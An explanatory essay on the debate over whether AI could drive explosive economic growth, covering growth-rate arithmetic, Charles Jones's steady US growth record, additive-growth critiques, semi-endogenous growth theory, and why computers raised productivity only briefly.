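# Why economists doubt explosive growth: steady growth rates, growth models and the choice of historical precedent

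## What is explosive growth, and what is the disagreement about?

Explosive growth is growth of world output by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. The idea comes up mostly in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers expect explosive growth once machines can do all the work that people do, and many economists doubt it. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set the threshold at 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, kept that threshold but also required world output to be 30 percent above its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound after a disaster does not count.

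Output here means gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Gross world product (GWP) is the total for all countries. What people produce and sell is also somebody's income, so economists treat GDP divided by population as average income per person. Total output usually grows at a different rate from income per person because population changes too. If a country's population grows by 1 percent a year and its income per person by 2 percent, its total output grows by about 3 percent. Income per person in the United States has grown at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones noted in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). World output has lately grown at about 3 percent a year, so growth of 30 percent would be ten times as fast.

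### Growth rates and doubling times

Growth compounds because each year's increase builds on the earlier ones. An economy growing at a yearly rate g, expressed as a decimal, doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. For small rates, this is about 70 divided by the growth rate in percent.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
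| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise readers to decide first how much richer people will be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate that implies. Someone who expects incomes to double in that time expects growth of 4.7 percent a year, which they already regard as massive. The exercise makes it harder to predict 30 percent growth casually, but it isn't evidence against that figure, because everyone's sense of how rich people could plausibly become in 15 years comes from living with slow growth.

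In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, Clancy calculated that ten years of growth at 20 percent would equal about 90 years at the usual 2 percent. Ten years at 30 percent would equal more than 130 years.

### The frontier and the countries behind it

The frontier is economists' term for the country or countries with the most advanced technology and the highest income per person, and they usually use the United States to represent it. Davidson says that many forecasters split world growth into growth of income per person at the frontier, population growth, and catch-up growth, which is the extra growth of poorer countries as they close the gap with the frontier.

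China is the best-known case of catch-up. For long stretches after the late 1970s, its economy grew at around 10 percent a year, which doubles output in about seven years. This growth relied on technology that already existed elsewhere, such as power stations, assembly lines and mobile phones. Chinese firms could buy, license or copy it, and millions of people could leave farms for factories that used it. As the gap with richer economies narrows, there is less left to copy and growth slows. A frontier economy has nobody ahead of it to copy, so it has to wait for new technology to be invented.

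This is why a decade of 10 percent growth in China does not show that the United States could do the same. Some economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* goes further, arguing that a world economy that doubled every two or three years would have no precedent even among countries catching up. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu still found the Asian booms relevant, arguing that double-digit growth has happened several times, so nobody should treat it as close to impossible. Clancy agreed, but replied that hardly anyone attributes those booms to a sudden influx of intelligence.

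### Productivity and general-purpose technologies

A country can produce more because more people work, because they have more machines and buildings, or because they get more out of the same people and machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the name for this last part. Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard equation in which it appears as the letter A:

Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α)

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), and α, which they set at 0.7, is the weight of labour. The growth of output is roughly the growth of A, plus 0.7 times the growth of labour, plus 0.3 times the growth of capital. In an invented country where labour grows by 1 percent, capital by 3 percent and output by 2.6 percent, labour accounts for 0.7 points of output growth and capital for 0.9. The remaining point is TFP growth, which is the growth of A. Economists calculate A as what is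 left over because they can't observe it directly, so it includes the effects of new ideas and better management as well as any errors in the other measurements.

Economists use the term "general-purpose technologies" for technologies that matter to nearly every industry, such as electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer. ITIF (2018), a technology-policy think tank, cites an estimate that electricity and the combustion engine together produced 30 percent of US productivity growth between 1899 and 1941, and thinks the true share was probably higher.

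However, a technology can account for a large share of growth without making growth faster than before. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, raises the possibility that the US economy needed all its great inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. In that case, each new technology replaces the gains from older ones as they run out.

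### Modest acceleration, explosive growth and singularity

People who say AI will "speed up growth" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may give little support to the others.

Most economists who publish forecasts expect AI to speed up growth modestly. In the economist Tom Cunningham's collection, *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (2025), the bank Goldman Sachs expected AI to add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years after businesses widely adopt it. The Penn Wharton estimate in the same collection is 0.15 points. The economist Daron Acemoglu is also near the bottom of the range. According to Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), he expects AI to raise US GDP by less than 2 percent over a decade. These effects are not trivial. Labour productivity in the G7 countries grew by only 0.6 percent a year between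 2014 and 2023, according to OECD figures in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026), so Goldman's addition would more than triple a rate like that.

A modest acceleration may also be temporary. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) explains the difference between a level effect and a growth effect. Suppose that, over ten years, a technology makes an economy 20 percent richer than it would otherwise have been. Growth runs about 1.8 percentage points higher during that decade, then returns to its old rate. This is a level effect, because people stay richer but their incomes do not keep growing faster.

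Explosive growth means growth above 30 percent a year, far higher than the modest forecasts. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published three scenarios for the US economy, and growth reaches 15 percent even in the one it labels "extreme", according to the Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. That would be very high by historical standards for a rich country, but it is half the threshold. Writers also disagree about how long the fast growth must last. One year is enough under Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, while Besiroglu asked for at least a decade in the debate with Clancy.

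Economists use the word "singularity" for two kinds of growth path. In the first, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose an economy takes 16 years to double, then 8, then 4, then 2, with every doubling taking half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 32 years, so output becomes infinite at the end of that period. In the second, milder kind, the growth rate rises without limit, say by one percentage point every year, but output stays finite on every date. AI Frontiers uses the word more loosely, for an economy whose growth rises from 2 percent in the first year to 25 percent in the tenth.

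One objection Davidson lists to models with a singularity is that no real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. This is a weaker objection to explosive growth. In the example above, the economy passes 30 percent growth when its fourth doubling begins, four years before output would become infinite. If a shortage of land or energy stopped the process there, explosive growth would still have taken place. An economy that grew at a steady 30 percent would never reach a singularity.

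### Priors and reference classes

Much of the argument is about which prior to start from, and which reference class to base it on. A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering the evidence specific to the case. A reference class is the set of past cases that the prior comes from.

Suppose a builder promises a family a new kitchen in six weeks. Before looking at his plans, they ask around and learn that two of the last ten kitchens in their street were ready on time. Those ten kitchens are the reference class, and they suggest a prior of 20 percent that his will be too. Then the builder mentions that this kitchen comes from a factory in finished sections, whereas carpenters built the other ten on the spot. If eight of the last ten factory kitchens were on time, the prior would become 80 percent. It would change only because the family compared his kitchen with a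 different group, since they have learned nothing about how well this builder works.

People's initial views on explosive growth can survive a lot of argument. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, to estimate the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The median AI expert said 25 percent and the median superforecaster 5 percent. The organisers then had the two groups share their arguments, and paid rewards for predicting what the other side would say. By the end, the AI experts' median was still 25 percent and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5 percent. In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposed views each spent between 20 and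 80 hours on the other side's case, and their forecasts did not converge either.

Asterisk attributes this to priors and weak evidence, which together can leave people far apart. If a piece of evidence is four times as likely to appear when very fast growth is coming as when it is not, someone who starts with a 2.5 percent probability of such growth should move to about 9 percent. Someone who starts at 25 percent should move to about 57 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but only the second now thinks very fast growth is more likely than not.

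### The two positions

Many economists start from the record of steady growth. Frontier growth stayed near 2 percent a year while the United States took up electricity, the car, antibiotics and the computer. These economists see AI as the latest general-purpose technology, possibly the most important yet, and want strong evidence before concluding that it will break the pattern. Most accept that AI could raise growth, but they expect firms to need years to reorganise. They also expect total output to be held back by what Jones calls weak links, the essential tasks that machines still do slowly or badly, however cheap everything else becomes. They generally don't call explosive growth impossible. Moll and Imas show that a textbook growth model produces it once capital can replace labour. They doubt whether the conditions for this will hold in practice within the next 10 to 15 years, and they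 think growth of 4 to 5 percent a year is a more reasonable baseline.

Takeoff modelers, who study how AI might rapidly accelerate growth, start from what happens once machines can do all human work. Today a country can invest its output in making more machines, but not in making more adult workers. AI that fully replaced a worker would make labour an accumulable input, meaning one that people can increase by investing output in it. More output would pay for more AI workers, who would produce more output and more new ideas, which would raise productivity again. Electricity and computers replaced people in only some tasks, so takeoff modelers think they never created this feedback loop and that the last 150 years are the wrong precedent. They look instead to the much longer record, in which world growth sped up. They are not all confident. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is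 plausible but far from certain, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

Part of the disagreement is about what the AI can do. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, which draws on interviews with both camps, reports less disagreement about the effects of truly human-level AI than its writer had expected. Davidson's argument depends on machines that can replace workers everywhere, including robots that can fix a leaking toilet. Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University who found the 30 percent figure implausible, accepted that robots with the physical and mental abilities of people could bring "really rapid growth". But people who assume the same capabilities can still disagree about growth. Clancy and Besiroglu both assumed an AI able to do most or all human tasks, yet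 Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65 percent chance and Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent.

The other part of the disagreement is about dates. In August 2026 Moll and one partner staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US income per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. At four to one, the bet favours MacAskill's side if the chance of that is above 20 percent. A takeoff modeler who expects explosive growth in the 2060s could comfortably take Moll's side. Moll and Imas say they don't want to argue about the economy of 2080 or 2100.

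## How steady has growth been in the richest economies, and what does that show?

Economists who doubt explosive growth often start from a chart showing that income per person in the United States has stayed close to a straight line since about 1870. Charles Jones put a version of it in his doctoral thesis and has used it ever since. The version in his paper for the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers, *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023), uses estimates by Robert Barro and José Ursúa for the years up to 1928 and the official national accounts after that.

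The line is straight because Jones used a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps up the side of the chart are equal multiples. His steps are doublings: $4,000, $8,000, $16,000, $32,000 and $64,000, in 2022 prices. On an ordinary scale, steady growth looks like a curve that keeps getting steeper, since 2 percent of a large income is more dollars than 2 percent of a small one. If income starts at y₀ and grows at a continuous rate g, then after t years

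ln y = ln y₀ + g × t

This is the equation of a straight line with slope g. A lasting rise in the growth rate would bend the line upward, and a one-off gain would shift it up without changing its slope.

Over 150 years, a lasting one-point change in the growth rate would be obvious. Growth of 2 percent a year for that long multiplies income by about 20, and growth of 3 percent multiplies it by about 84. If growth had risen from 2 to 3 percent halfway through, Americans would now be about twice as rich as they are. Smaller changes are harder to see. A rise of 0.2 points that lasted 50 years would leave income only 10 percent above the earlier trend, and a bad recession can lower income by about that much.

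### Testing the straight line

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, imagined an economist in 1929 who has good income figures going back to 1880, draws a straight line through them on a logarithmic scale, and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5 percent higher than actual income. Over 58 years, that amounts to overestimating growth by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

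Jones also ran formal tests on yearly growth rates from 1880 to 1987. He estimated a gradual rise of 0.013 percentage points per decade, which he could not distinguish from zero. The most likely date for a single lasting shift was 1933, but the shift was not statistically significant. When growth was above or below average in one year, only about a quarter of the gap carried over into the next. Leaving out the Depression and the war, average growth differed by less than 0.1 percentage points between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987.

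However, Jones pointed out that his estimates were imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between those two periods ran from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. The uncertainty is about the underlying growth rate, which economists have to infer from years of boom and slump, rather than about how much income actually grew. The underlying rate could have risen by a full percentage point after the war, and a run of bad luck could have hidden the increase. Luck probably also contributed to the accurate forecast for 1987, since the same line would have seemed far off in 1933.

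### Where growth has been less steady

Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, gave growth rates for shorter periods and said the straight line was only an approximation.

| Period | Yearly growth of US income per person |
|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.75% |
| 1950–1994 | 1.95% |
| 1950s and 1960s | 2.20% |
| 1970–1994 | 1.74% |

He estimated average growth at 1.8 percent a year over 125 years, but in later work, using other data and more recent years, he estimated it at 2 percent. Over 150 years, income would multiply by about 14 at 1.8 percent and by about 20 at 2 percent. "Two percent for 150 years" is therefore a round number, though all of these rates are far below the growth that takeoff modelers have in mind.

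The Depression and the war are the largest interruption to steady growth. Income fell far below the trend line in the early 1930s, rose above it during the war, and then returned to it. That return is part of what makes the chart so striking, but it also makes the middle of the record hard to interpret, because a lasting change in productivity could have begun there without showing on the chart.

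Growth has been less steady in other rich countries. In 1995 Jones compared average growth in 14 of them before 1929 and after 1950, and it was higher in the later period in every one.

| Country | Change in average growth, 1900–1929 to 1950–1987 | Trend in growth after 1950, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | +4.0 points | −1.8 points |
| Germany | +2.2 points | −1.5 points |
| Italy | +2.2 points | −1.0 points |
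| Britain | +1.6 points | none |
| France | +1.5 points | −0.9 points |
| Canada | +0.6 points | +0.2 points |

The rise was statistically significant in six of the 14 countries, and five of those six had suffered badly in the war. Jones suggested that rebuilding explained the rise. A country that has lost its factories gets a large return from each new one, so it grows quickly at first and slows as it recovers. Japan and Germany fit this explanation well, but Britain fits it less well because its growth rose and then showed no tendency to fall before 1988.

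Economists who use the United States to represent the frontier can attribute most of this to rebuilding and catch-up. But the United States was not always the frontier. The economist Thomas Philippon uses Britain for productivity before 1900, so early American growth may partly reflect catch-up too. The steady series also covers only one country, which economists chose knowing how well it had done.

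Growth has also slowed recently. According to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), US output per hour grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by 1.6 percent a year since. After 18 years, output per hour is about 12 percent lower than it would have been at the earlier rate. Jones (2023) found a similar slowdown in total factor productivity (TFP). In private business, TFP growth fell from 1.1 percent a year in 1990–2003 to 0.6 percent in 2003–2022.

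Some economists think the slowdown is partly a measurement error, because GDP misses much of the value of free services such as online search. Jones replied by looking at manufacturing, where output is easiest to measure. The slowdown there was worse, with growth falling from 1.6 percent a year to 0.4 percent.

### Does productivity grow by percentages at all?

Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) argued that there was no slowdown to explain, because TFP had never grown by a steady percentage. He found that US TFP, set at 1 in 1947, has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That gain was 2.45 percent of TFP in the first year, half that about 40 years later, when TFP had doubled, and about 1 percent after 60 years.

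To test this, Philippon invented two forecasters, George and Daniela, who use US TFP data from 1947 to 1983 to predict TFP up to 2019. George assumes that TFP grows by a constant percentage each year, while Daniela assumes that it grows by a constant amount. Both assumptions fit the data up to 1983 about equally well, but Daniela's forecast comes much closer to the actual figures. George's forecast is too high, so he sees a slowdown in the following decades that he can't explain. Philippon then made ten-year forecasts under both assumptions from 1890 onward. For the United States, the errors from assuming a constant percentage were at least 25 percent larger, and assuming a constant amount gave better forecasts in all 23 countries he examined.

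Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested again whether growth comes in constant percentages or constant amounts. They started with a strong prior in favour of constant percentages and updated it as each forecast could be checked. By 2022 almost all the probability had moved to constant amounts. The data up to 1960 were inconclusive, partly because neither method predicted a jump in productivity in the 1930s. Their calculation compares only these two possibilities, and they accept that a process somewhere between the two might do just as well.

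Two things reconcile this with the straight line for income. First, when TFP rises, firms invest in more capital for each worker, so income rises more than TFP does. With the weight Philippon gives capital, doubling TFP eventually multiplies output per hour by about 2.7. Second, TFP growth jumped in the 1930s. With TFP set at 1 in 1890, the 2026 paper estimates yearly gains of about 0.02 until the 1930s and about 0.07 by 1950. The straight line therefore spans two long periods of slowing productivity growth with a sharp acceleration between them.

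Philippon attributes that acceleration to the large-scale use of electricity. By his estimates, TFP growth rose from about 1 percent a year to 3.3 percent during the boom. If he is right, at least one technology did speed up growth, contrary to the claim that none ever has, and the effect disappears from the long-run average because growth was slowing before and after it. This doesn't help the case for explosive growth much, because growth during the boom was far below 30 percent a year, and on Philippon's account the growth rate drifts toward zero unless there is another jump. He calculated that, with a constant population, US output in 2060 would be about 1.6 times its 2020 level if TFP keeps rising by constant amounts, and twice its 2020 level if TFP grows by a constant percentage.

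Philippon also offered an argument that doesn't depend on forecasting. If the boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier and productivity grew by percentages, every later invention would have built on the early gain, and output per hour today would be twice as high. He finds this implausible. If productivity grew by constant amounts instead, output per hour would be about 15 percent higher. That seems more reasonable to me, but less so to readers who think each invention makes the next one easier, which is what the two sides disagree about.

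### The argument from past technologies

Jones's 2026 essay uses the chart to make an argument about AI. In the passage that Conversable Economist reprints, he begins in the 1870s, when Thomas Edison was starting his experiments with electric light. Fifty years later, electricity had transformed factories and cities. The internal combustion engine, aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet also arrived during the 150 years on the chart. Any of these technologies might have raised the long-run growth rate, but Jones concludes that apparently none did. Anyone who thinks AI is comparable to them should therefore expect the growth rate to stay about the same.

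Jones adds that many of these inventions also partly automated research, for instance through better scientific instruments. Earlier technologies therefore already did some of what takeoff modelers expect of AI, yet growth stayed near 2 percent.

The argument has less data behind it than 150 years might suggest. It relies on a handful of major technologies, and they overlapped, so nobody can observe the effect of each one separately. The chart also can't show how fast the economy would have grown without them, because that depends on why growth was steady.

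### Why did growth stay near 2 percent?

New technologies may make people richer without changing the long-run growth rate, because something else determines it. If so, the record of steady growth is strong evidence that AI will also make people richer at about the usual pace.

Many things that economists expected to raise growth, including schooling, trade and the number of scientists, changed enormously during the twentieth century. In the models that Jones tested in 1995, a lasting increase in research effort produces a lasting increase in the growth rate. Since the growth rate had not increased, he concluded that either none of these changes had a large lasting effect on it or their effects had somehow cancelled out.

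In a later set of slides, Jones (2025) explains how they could cancel out. He writes growth as research productivity multiplied by research effort. If ideas get harder to find, each researcher contributes less to growth, so a country needs more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. This is the central idea of semi-endogenous growth theory.

Jones's favourite example is computer chips, which he studied with Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb in a paper published in 2020. From the 1970s to the 2010s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. That growth, about 35 percent a year, looks as steady as the line for US income. But the research effort behind it doubled roughly every decade. Jones reports that by the 2010s each doubling of transistors took 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, so research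 productivity had fallen to one-eighteenth.

Philippon objects that this calculation treats every doubling as the same amount of progress, whether engineers add a few thousand transistors or a few billion. Philippon cites Alexey Guzey and colleagues, who instead counted the transistors added per researcher and found that research productivity had risen a lot. Both calculations can be correct, but doublings are the relevant measure for explaining why the growth rate stayed constant, and sustaining them clearly took far more people.

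The same thing happened across the economy. Jones's 2023 figures show US investment in research, software and other intellectual property rising from around 1 percent of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6 percent. In his 2002 paper, Jones calculated how much such increases had contributed to growth. He counted researchers in France, West Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States, assuming that new ideas from any of these countries benefit all of them. Their number grew by 4.8 percent a year between 1950 and 1993, or about eightfold.

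| Source of growth in US output per hour, 1950–1993 | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.63 |
| A larger share of workers doing research | 0.97 |
| More workers in the five countries | 0.32 |
| Capital and other changes | 0.08 |
| Total | 2.00 |

The schooling figure is easy to check. Average schooling among American adults rose by about four years over the 43 years Jones studied, and wage studies suggest that a year of schooling makes a worker about 7 percent more productive. Four more years therefore add about 28 percent to productivity over the period.

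More schooling and a rising share of researchers together account for 80 percent of growth in this calculation. Neither trend can continue forever, because people can't spend their whole lives in school and a country can't have more researchers than workers. Jones therefore distinguished a constant growth path from a balanced growth path. Growth is steady on both, but only a balanced growth path can continue indefinitely. Similarly, a family could raise its income steadily for a long time if each member added an hour to their work week every year, but its past income wouldn't show that they would eventually run out of hours.

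Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, similarly attributed more than three-quarters of growth since 1950 to schooling and research intensity. In 2023 Jones added other temporary sources, such as the removal of barriers that had kept women and Black Americans out of skilled jobs, and attributed about 85 percent of growth to all temporary sources combined. These estimates agree, but Jones produced or co-wrote all of them using the same basic theory, so they are not independent confirmation.

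Research is also hard to measure. Jones noted that it has become more formal, so official counts may exaggerate its growth, and that they probably left out people like the young Steve Jobs and Bill Gates. When he assumed that a quarter of growth came from causes outside his model, schooling and research intensity still explained at least 60 percent. The explanation is less certain for the first 80 years of the chart because his detailed figures begin only in 1950.

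### What rising research effort means for forecasts

If Jones is right, the straight line is the combined result of research getting harder and people putting much more into it. Extending the line assumes that these two forces will keep balancing each other, and there are reasons to think they won't.

Growth could fall, because schooling has nearly stopped rising among younger Americans and population growth is slowing in most of the world. In a 2023 paper, Jones suggested that growth might be only about 0.3 percent a year once its temporary sources run out. He warned that the exact numbers are uncertain and expected growing numbers of researchers in China and India to delay the decline. Still, 2 percent may be too high a baseline for a future without AI.

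AI could therefore have a large effect and still leave the line unbroken. Suppose growth would have fallen to 0.3 percent a year without AI, and AI kept it at 2 percent. After 25 years, Americans would be about 50 percent richer than they would otherwise have been, yet the chart would show no change in the trend. Electricity and computers may have sustained growth in the same way.

Growth could also rise. In the past, research effort could increase only as fast as people could train and pay more researchers. If AI systems could do a researcher's whole job, companies could increase research effort by building more computers. The historical record shows what happened when the number of researchers grew by about 5 percent a year, but it includes no period when research effort grew ten or twenty times as fast.

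Jones's 2002 estimates give a rough idea of what explosive growth would require. In his preferred calculation for a constant growth path, 1 percent more researchers eventually raises output per hour by about 0.27 percent. For new ideas alone to produce growth of 30 percent a year, research effort would have to multiply by about 2.7 every year. The number of human researchers took about two decades to grow that much after 1950. Jones considered gains between 0.05 and 0.33 percent plausible. At the bottom of that range, research effort would have to grow 190-fold every year, which seems implausible. These figures extrapolate his estimates far beyond his data, and they leave out AI workers who produce ordinary goods and services. But they show that steady growth in the past is compatible with very different responses to a surge in research.

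The record of steady growth is still some evidence against a rapid acceleration. Computers and scientific instruments took over many research tasks, but research became harder quickly enough to offset the gains. An AI that takes over some more of those tasks, while people remain essential for the rest, might also fail to speed up growth. An AI that replaces researchers completely would be a different case, which no one has yet observed.

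In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) said that a career spent on this chart inclined him to pessimism about AI raising growth. But he now finds the case for an acceleration persuasive over the next 25 years, though not necessarily over the next five, and described another stretch of 2 percent growth as the worst case.

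## Why did computers not speed up growth?

Computers did speed up growth in the United States, but only for about ten years and by little more than one percentage point. Economists have measured the effects of computers far more closely than those of electricity or the car, so computers are the best test of how a celebrated new technology affects an economy's growth rate.

### The productivity paradox

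The economist Chad Syverson, in a 2017 paper, divided the postwar record of US output per hour into four periods.

| Period | Yearly growth of US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% |

Output per hour doubles in 26 years if it grows 2.7 percent a year, but takes 47 years at 1.5 percent. The slowdown after 1973 hit most rich countries at about the same time. Computers did not cause it, but economists were puzzled that they did so little to end it. American firms bought mainframes through the 1970s and personal computers through the 1980s, yet productivity kept growing slowly. Robert Solow, who won the Nobel Prize in 1987 for his work on growth, wrote in the *New York Times* that year: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the productivity paradox, or Solow's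 paradox.

Growth in output per hour picked up around 1995. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2000 that making and using information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the acceleration. Ten years of growth at 2.8 percent instead of 1.5 percent leaves output per hour about 14 percent higher. That is a large gain, but it barely shows on a chart covering 150 years.

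The surge ended around 2004, before the financial crisis and just as broadband was reaching most homes. The economist John Fernald found that the slowdown was concentrated in industries that made computers or used them heavily. He concluded that growth had returned to normal after an exceptional decade. An explanation of the paradox therefore has to account for why the surge ended as well as why it took so long to start.

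### Did the statistics miss the gains?

In 1994 the economist Zvi Griliches pointed out that most computers went to service industries, where productivity figures are least reliable. For many years, US statisticians estimated the output of banks from the amount of work their employees did. Under that method, a cash machine that let a bank serve the same customers with fewer tellers would look like a fall in output. Statisticians also report too little growth when they subtract too much inflation. In 1996 a government commission led by Michael Boskin estimated that the consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, partly because it missed improvements in quality.

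These errors were real, but an error of constant size lowers measured growth equally in every period. Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it got worse when the slowdown began. Syverson tested this for the slowdown after 2004. By his calculation, the United States would have produced about $3 trillion more a year by 2015 if productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate. Published estimates of what free internet services were worth to their users were far smaller. The slowdown was also no larger in countries that used more information technology. David Byrne, Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found in 2016 that errors in measuring computer hardware had been larger during the surge than after it, so correcting them makes the later slowdown larger.

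### Private gains and small shares

Some uses of computers make one firm richer at another's expense. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a cable between Chicago and New York that reportedly cost $300 million and cut the round trip for trading data from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Traders who used it could trade at a price before slower rivals could, but the cable added almost nothing to the economy's total output.

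Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that several hundred large American companies earned high returns on computers from 1987 to 1991, when the national figures still showed little benefit. Firms could have earned such returns by taking business from rivals, but if all the gains came that way, an industry that bought many computers would do no better than one that bought few. Kevin Stiroh showed in 2002 that productivity had accelerated most in the industries that had invested most heavily in information technology. Competition for rivals' business therefore probably wasted some of the investment, but not most of it.

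Oliner and Sichel offered a simpler explanation in 1994, when they calculated that computers made up only about 2 percent of American firms' capital. Such a small share can improve very quickly without changing the total much. TFP in the computer and electronics industry grew by 12.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2017, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary 2026 paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford. If such an industry makes up 2 percent of the economy, it adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to overall annual growth.

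This explanation fits the late 1990s, when firms invested much more in information technology and growth rose. It doesn't explain why computers' share of the economy didn't keep growing as they improved.

### The productivity J-curve

A firm that buys computers usually has to change how it works before it gets their full benefit. The benefits of electric motors took decades to appear for similar reasons. Brynjolfsson and Hitt followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994 and compared changes in computer use with changes in productivity. Over one year, computers raised output about as much as any other investment of the same cost. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large.

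Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson proposed a theory of this delay in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). They argued that reorganisation is a form of investment and that statisticians miss most of it.

1. The retailer has 100 employees and sells 100 units a year. It buys computers and moves ten people from selling to redesigning its stock control. Sales fall to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent.
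2. The ten people are producing something valuable, a better way to run the business. Statisticians would count a new warehouse as output, but they don't count this, so they understate what the retailer produces.
3. The redesign ends, the ten people go back to selling, and sales reach 115. Measured productivity has risen by 28 percent from its low point.
4. Part of that increase is a return on the earlier work, just as part of a shop's income is a return on its building. Statisticians have no record of the earlier investment, so they attribute the whole increase to TFP and overstate its growth.

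On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J. For a whole economy, the error is approximately

measured TFP growth = true TFP growth − u × i + k × c

Here u is the share of output that goes into unrecorded investment, i is the growth rate of that investment, k is the share of income that comes from know-how firms have already built, and c is the growth rate of that know-how. In the early years, firms are increasing their investment quickly and have little know-how to earn from, so the subtraction is larger than the addition. Later, k has grown and investment has levelled off, so the addition is larger.

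Because nobody can observe unrecorded investment directly, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors inferred it from share prices. Investors value companies with many computers more highly than other companies, and the difference is far more than the computers cost. Some of that extra value may reflect market power or overpriced shares, so the method could overstate the investment.

After correcting for unrecorded investment, "The Productivity J-Curve" puts US TFP 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The correction adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth between those dates, while growth in output per hour had slowed by 1.5 points. The J-curve helps explain why the gains from computers came late, but it accounts for only a small part of the slowdown after 2004. It also gives no reason to expect permanently faster growth, because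 measured productivity catches up with the true level and then grows at the true rate.

### Weak links

Jones attributes the modest gains to weak links, the essential tasks that hold back total output when they improve slowly. In his 2026 essay, he notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

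How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, s, which measures how far people switch toward a task when it gets cheaper. If s is 0.5 and computing becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to everything else, people use about 5 percent more of it relative to everything else, so computing's share of their spending falls.

Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share x of all costs, and the remaining tasks account for 1 − x. Let a be the amount of the first group that gets done and b the amount of the rest, both set at 1 today. Total output is then

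Y = [x × a^((s−1)/s) + (1 − x) × b^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

With a and b equal to 1, output is also 1. Now let the first group become free, so that a grows without limit while b stays at 1. When s is below one, the exponent (s − 1)/s is negative, and a very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero. The first term disappears, leaving

Y = (1 − x)^(s/(s−1))

When s is 0.5, output behaves like the average speed of a trip. Cutting 2 minutes from a 100-minute trip raises the average speed by about 2 percent, and cutting 50 minutes doubles it. For lower values of s, the remaining tasks hold output back even more.

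| Share of costs that becomes free | Gain in output, s = 0.2 | Gain in output, s = 0.3 | Gain in output, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% |
| 90% | 78% | 168% | 900% |
| 99% | 216% | 620% | 9,900% |

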